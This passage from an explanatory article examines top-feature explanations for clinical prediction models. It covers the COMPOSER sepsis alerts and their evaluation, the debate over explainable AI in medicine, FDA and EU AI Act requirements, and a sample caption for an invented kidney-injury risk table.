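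Doctors who said they found the feature importance useful were no more likely than other doctors to be influenced by it. It is therefore risky to infer from the survey by Brown and colleagues, or from the interviews by Haas and colleagues, that a chart doctors like will change what happens to patients. The experiment measured how far doctors moved towards the recommendation, not whether patients would have done better on the new doses.

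### Top features at the bedside: COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. The University of California San Diego began using it in two emergency departments in December 2022. The system calculates a score every hour (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). If the score is above a threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees an alert with the model's top reasons for the score. The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already in progress, or that she will notify a physician immediately.

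In earlier testing at the chosen threshold, only about a fifth of alerts were correct. Seeing the top features might help a nurse to recognise false alerts, for example when a fast heart rate has an obvious explanation such as pain.

How the software calculates the list is less clear. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (2021) that the network's design allows both relevance scores and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer. Neither paper specifies which method produces the nurses' list. The same group's earlier sepsis model, *DeepAISE* (2019), used relevance scores, which the survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes as the gradient of the risk score with respect to each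 input. If COMPOSER's list also uses plain gradients, it could omit a very high lactate result, because the gradient is close to zero where the predicted risk has levelled off.

The age of a laboratory result also affects the list. COMPOSER multiplies each standardised value by a weight that falls with the time $\delta$, in hours, since the last measurement:

$$f(\delta) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right)$$

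Training adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each variable, starting from 1. At that value, a new result counts in full, a day-old result counts for 54% and a two-day-old result for 24%. Shashikumar and colleagues designed this weighting to take account of old results without letting the network learn from how often staff test a patient. As a side effect, an abnormal result can rank lower because it is old, even if the patient has not improved.

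The tests of DeepAISE support showing nurses a separate list of top features for each patient. When its developers treated top features as missing, accuracy fell further if they removed each patient's own top features for that hour than if they removed the features that ranked highest across all patients. Five intensive-care nurses who worked with the system remotely all said its screen became easier to use after the developers added the top factors, but the developers had also added workflow features.

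### Why COMPOSER's results don't show whether the list helped

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before the launch of COMPOSER with 1,152 in the five months after it. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. A statistical model accounting for season, patient characteristics and earlier trends predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, so they estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

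The estimated fall in mortality depends heavily on that prediction. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the before-and-after difference is only 0.8 percentage points. The rest comes from the statistical model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at one of the two hospitals but not at the other. The study had no comparison group during the same months, and Boussina and colleagues say their design does not allow definite conclusions about cause.

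Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the result reflects the combined effect of everything that changed at the launch. Nurses received alerts with a list of reasons, education sessions and regular feedback, and they could message a physician from inside the alert. Nobody received the alert without the list, so the study can't show whether mortality would have been different if the alert had said only "high risk of sepsis".

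Boussina and colleagues calculate that an 80-year-old man would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics if the nurse chose to notify a physician, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses presumably notified physicians about the patients who looked most ill, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway, so the difference doesn't show that notification sped up treatment.

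To test the top-feature list, researchers would send the alert to every nurse and randomly choose which alerts include the list. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) used a comparable design with 101 radiologists. Some saw only a language model's diagnosis, while others also saw alternative diagnoses or a chain of reasoning.

Mortality would be an impractical outcome for such a trial. If the list lowered mortality from 10.0% to 9.5%, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 55,000 patients with sepsis in each group. Enrollment would take 38 years at the rate the two San Diego departments saw such patients. A hospital could get an answer much sooner by measuring how often nurses escalate the true alerts and dismiss the false ones.

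### The dispute over explanations in medicine

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that clinicians should not rely on explanations of individual predictions. A heat map can show that a network used a region of an X-ray, but not what in that region affected the prediction. Doctors have to work that out themselves, and they tend to assume it was what a good doctor would have looked for. A top-feature list has the same problem, since "creatinine" could refer to a high value, a recent rise or the decision to order the test.

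Ghassemi and colleagues also point out that an explanation can itself be wrong, and that a doctor has no way to check it for an individual patient. If it looks reasonable, it may persuade her to accept a prediction that she would otherwise have questioned. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it is safe and effective, although its mechanism is still partly unclear. Ghassemi and colleagues want hospitals to judge models in the same way, by testing them thoroughly in different places and groups of patients, though they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

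Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use. A trial can show that a model helps on average, but a clinician has to decide about one patient, who may be unlike those in the trial. Without an explanation of the prediction, she can only follow it or ignore it. The comparison with paracetamol also has limits, because a risk model, unlike a drug, takes over part of the doctor's reasoning. If doctors are to remain responsible for decisions, they need some way to question the model's contribution. On this view, the faults of current explanation methods are a reason to improve them and to teach clinicians how to use them.

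The results for biased models support Ghassemi and colleagues, since clinicians followed bad predictions even when the heat maps showed why they were bad. But noticing a bias is hard, because the clinician has to realise, usually from a single case, that the model has learned something irrelevant. Cinà and colleagues' argument is stronger when a clinician can check the explanation against the patient's record. If someone types a creatinine of 12 instead of 1.2 and the predicted risk jumps, a list with creatinine far ahead of everything else points the clinician to the error.

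Software can catch some of these errors without an explanation. COMPOSER compares each patient's data with examples from its training set and reports "indeterminate" if the data are too different. Researchers could add typing errors to realistic records and test whether clinicians find more of them with a top-feature list than with only a warning about unusual data. If they did, that would support using the list to catch errors, even if it did not help with bias.

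### What American and European rules ask for

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and became more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, but it can't remove the review condition, which Congress set. In the guidance, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in validation. The FDA also doubts that clinicians have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent.

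A top-feature list would supply only part of this. It shows which inputs moved one output, but not the model's logic, training data or accuracy. The urgency of the decision is a further obstacle for a sepsis alert. The Florida surgical network would probably fail a separate condition, however well its output was explained, because the exemption excludes software that analyses patterns or signals from monitoring equipment, such as the network's operating-room data.

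The European Union's AI Act has three relevant articles on high-risk systems, which include many AI-based medical devices:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, including awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
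- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as emergency triage, and not to every medical device.

These duties now apply later than planned. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

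A top-feature list could help a hospital interpret an output under Article 13, if the instructions explain the baseline and the limits of the scores. It would not satisfy Article 86 by itself. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, and a list of scores doesn't show whether the doctor followed the model or what else she considered.

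Haas and colleagues note that developers usually need certification before they can use a system in live care, but must show that the system is transparent to get certified. Until then, they can test explanations only on prototypes, as Haas and colleagues did.

### A caption that clinicians can use

The table below shows a top-five list for an invented patient at the end of surgery. The model estimates a 31% risk of acute kidney injury. The table groups related features, and the last column gives each row's lowest and highest scores across five separate training runs of the network.

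| Feature group | Patient's value | Score (logits) | Range in five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tests | Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL (usual range 0.7–1.3) | +0.9 | +0.6 to +1.1 |
| Type of operation and surgical team | Open repair of the aorta | +0.7 | +0.5 to +1.0 |
| Blood pressure during surgery | Average mean pressure 64 mmHg | +0.4 | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| Age | 78 years | +0.3 | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| Heart rate during surgery | Average 58 beats per minute | −0.2 | −0.4 to +0.1 |
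| All other features | | +0.1 | |

A poor caption would be:

> "The top five risk factors behind this patient's 31% risk of kidney injury, identified by AI."

"Risk factors" suggests that treating them would protect the patient, which the scores can't show. The caption also leaves out the baseline and presents the order as settled, although kidney tests and the operation could change places in another network. A better caption would be:

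> "These features moved the model's estimate for this patient. The model estimates a 31% risk of kidney injury, compared with 5% for the reference group of 200 randomly chosen surgical patients at this hospital. The scores add up to the difference between the two estimates in logits (2.2). Kidney tests and the operation could rank in either order, and heart rate could have raised or lowered the estimate. The scores do not show what causes kidney injury, whether changing a feature would help, or how accurate the estimate is. Last year, 24% of patients with estimates between 25% and 35% developed kidney injury."

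Clinicians can use the last sentence, whose figure is also invented, to judge reliability, which nine people tried to do with a SHAP chart. They can also see from it that the model's estimates in this range have been somewhat too high.

The caption is long for a busy ward, and most clinicians surveyed by Brown and colleagues preferred short explanations. A screen could first show the two estimates and the warning about causes, with the rest one click away. Several people interviewed by Haas and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, with a quick chart by default and more detail on request.

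Before using the display, the hospital should test it on clinicians who have had no introduction to it. It could ask them whom the patient is being compared with (the 200 sampled patients), whether lowering her creatinine would protect her kidneys (the list can't show this), and which feature is certain to rank first (none is).
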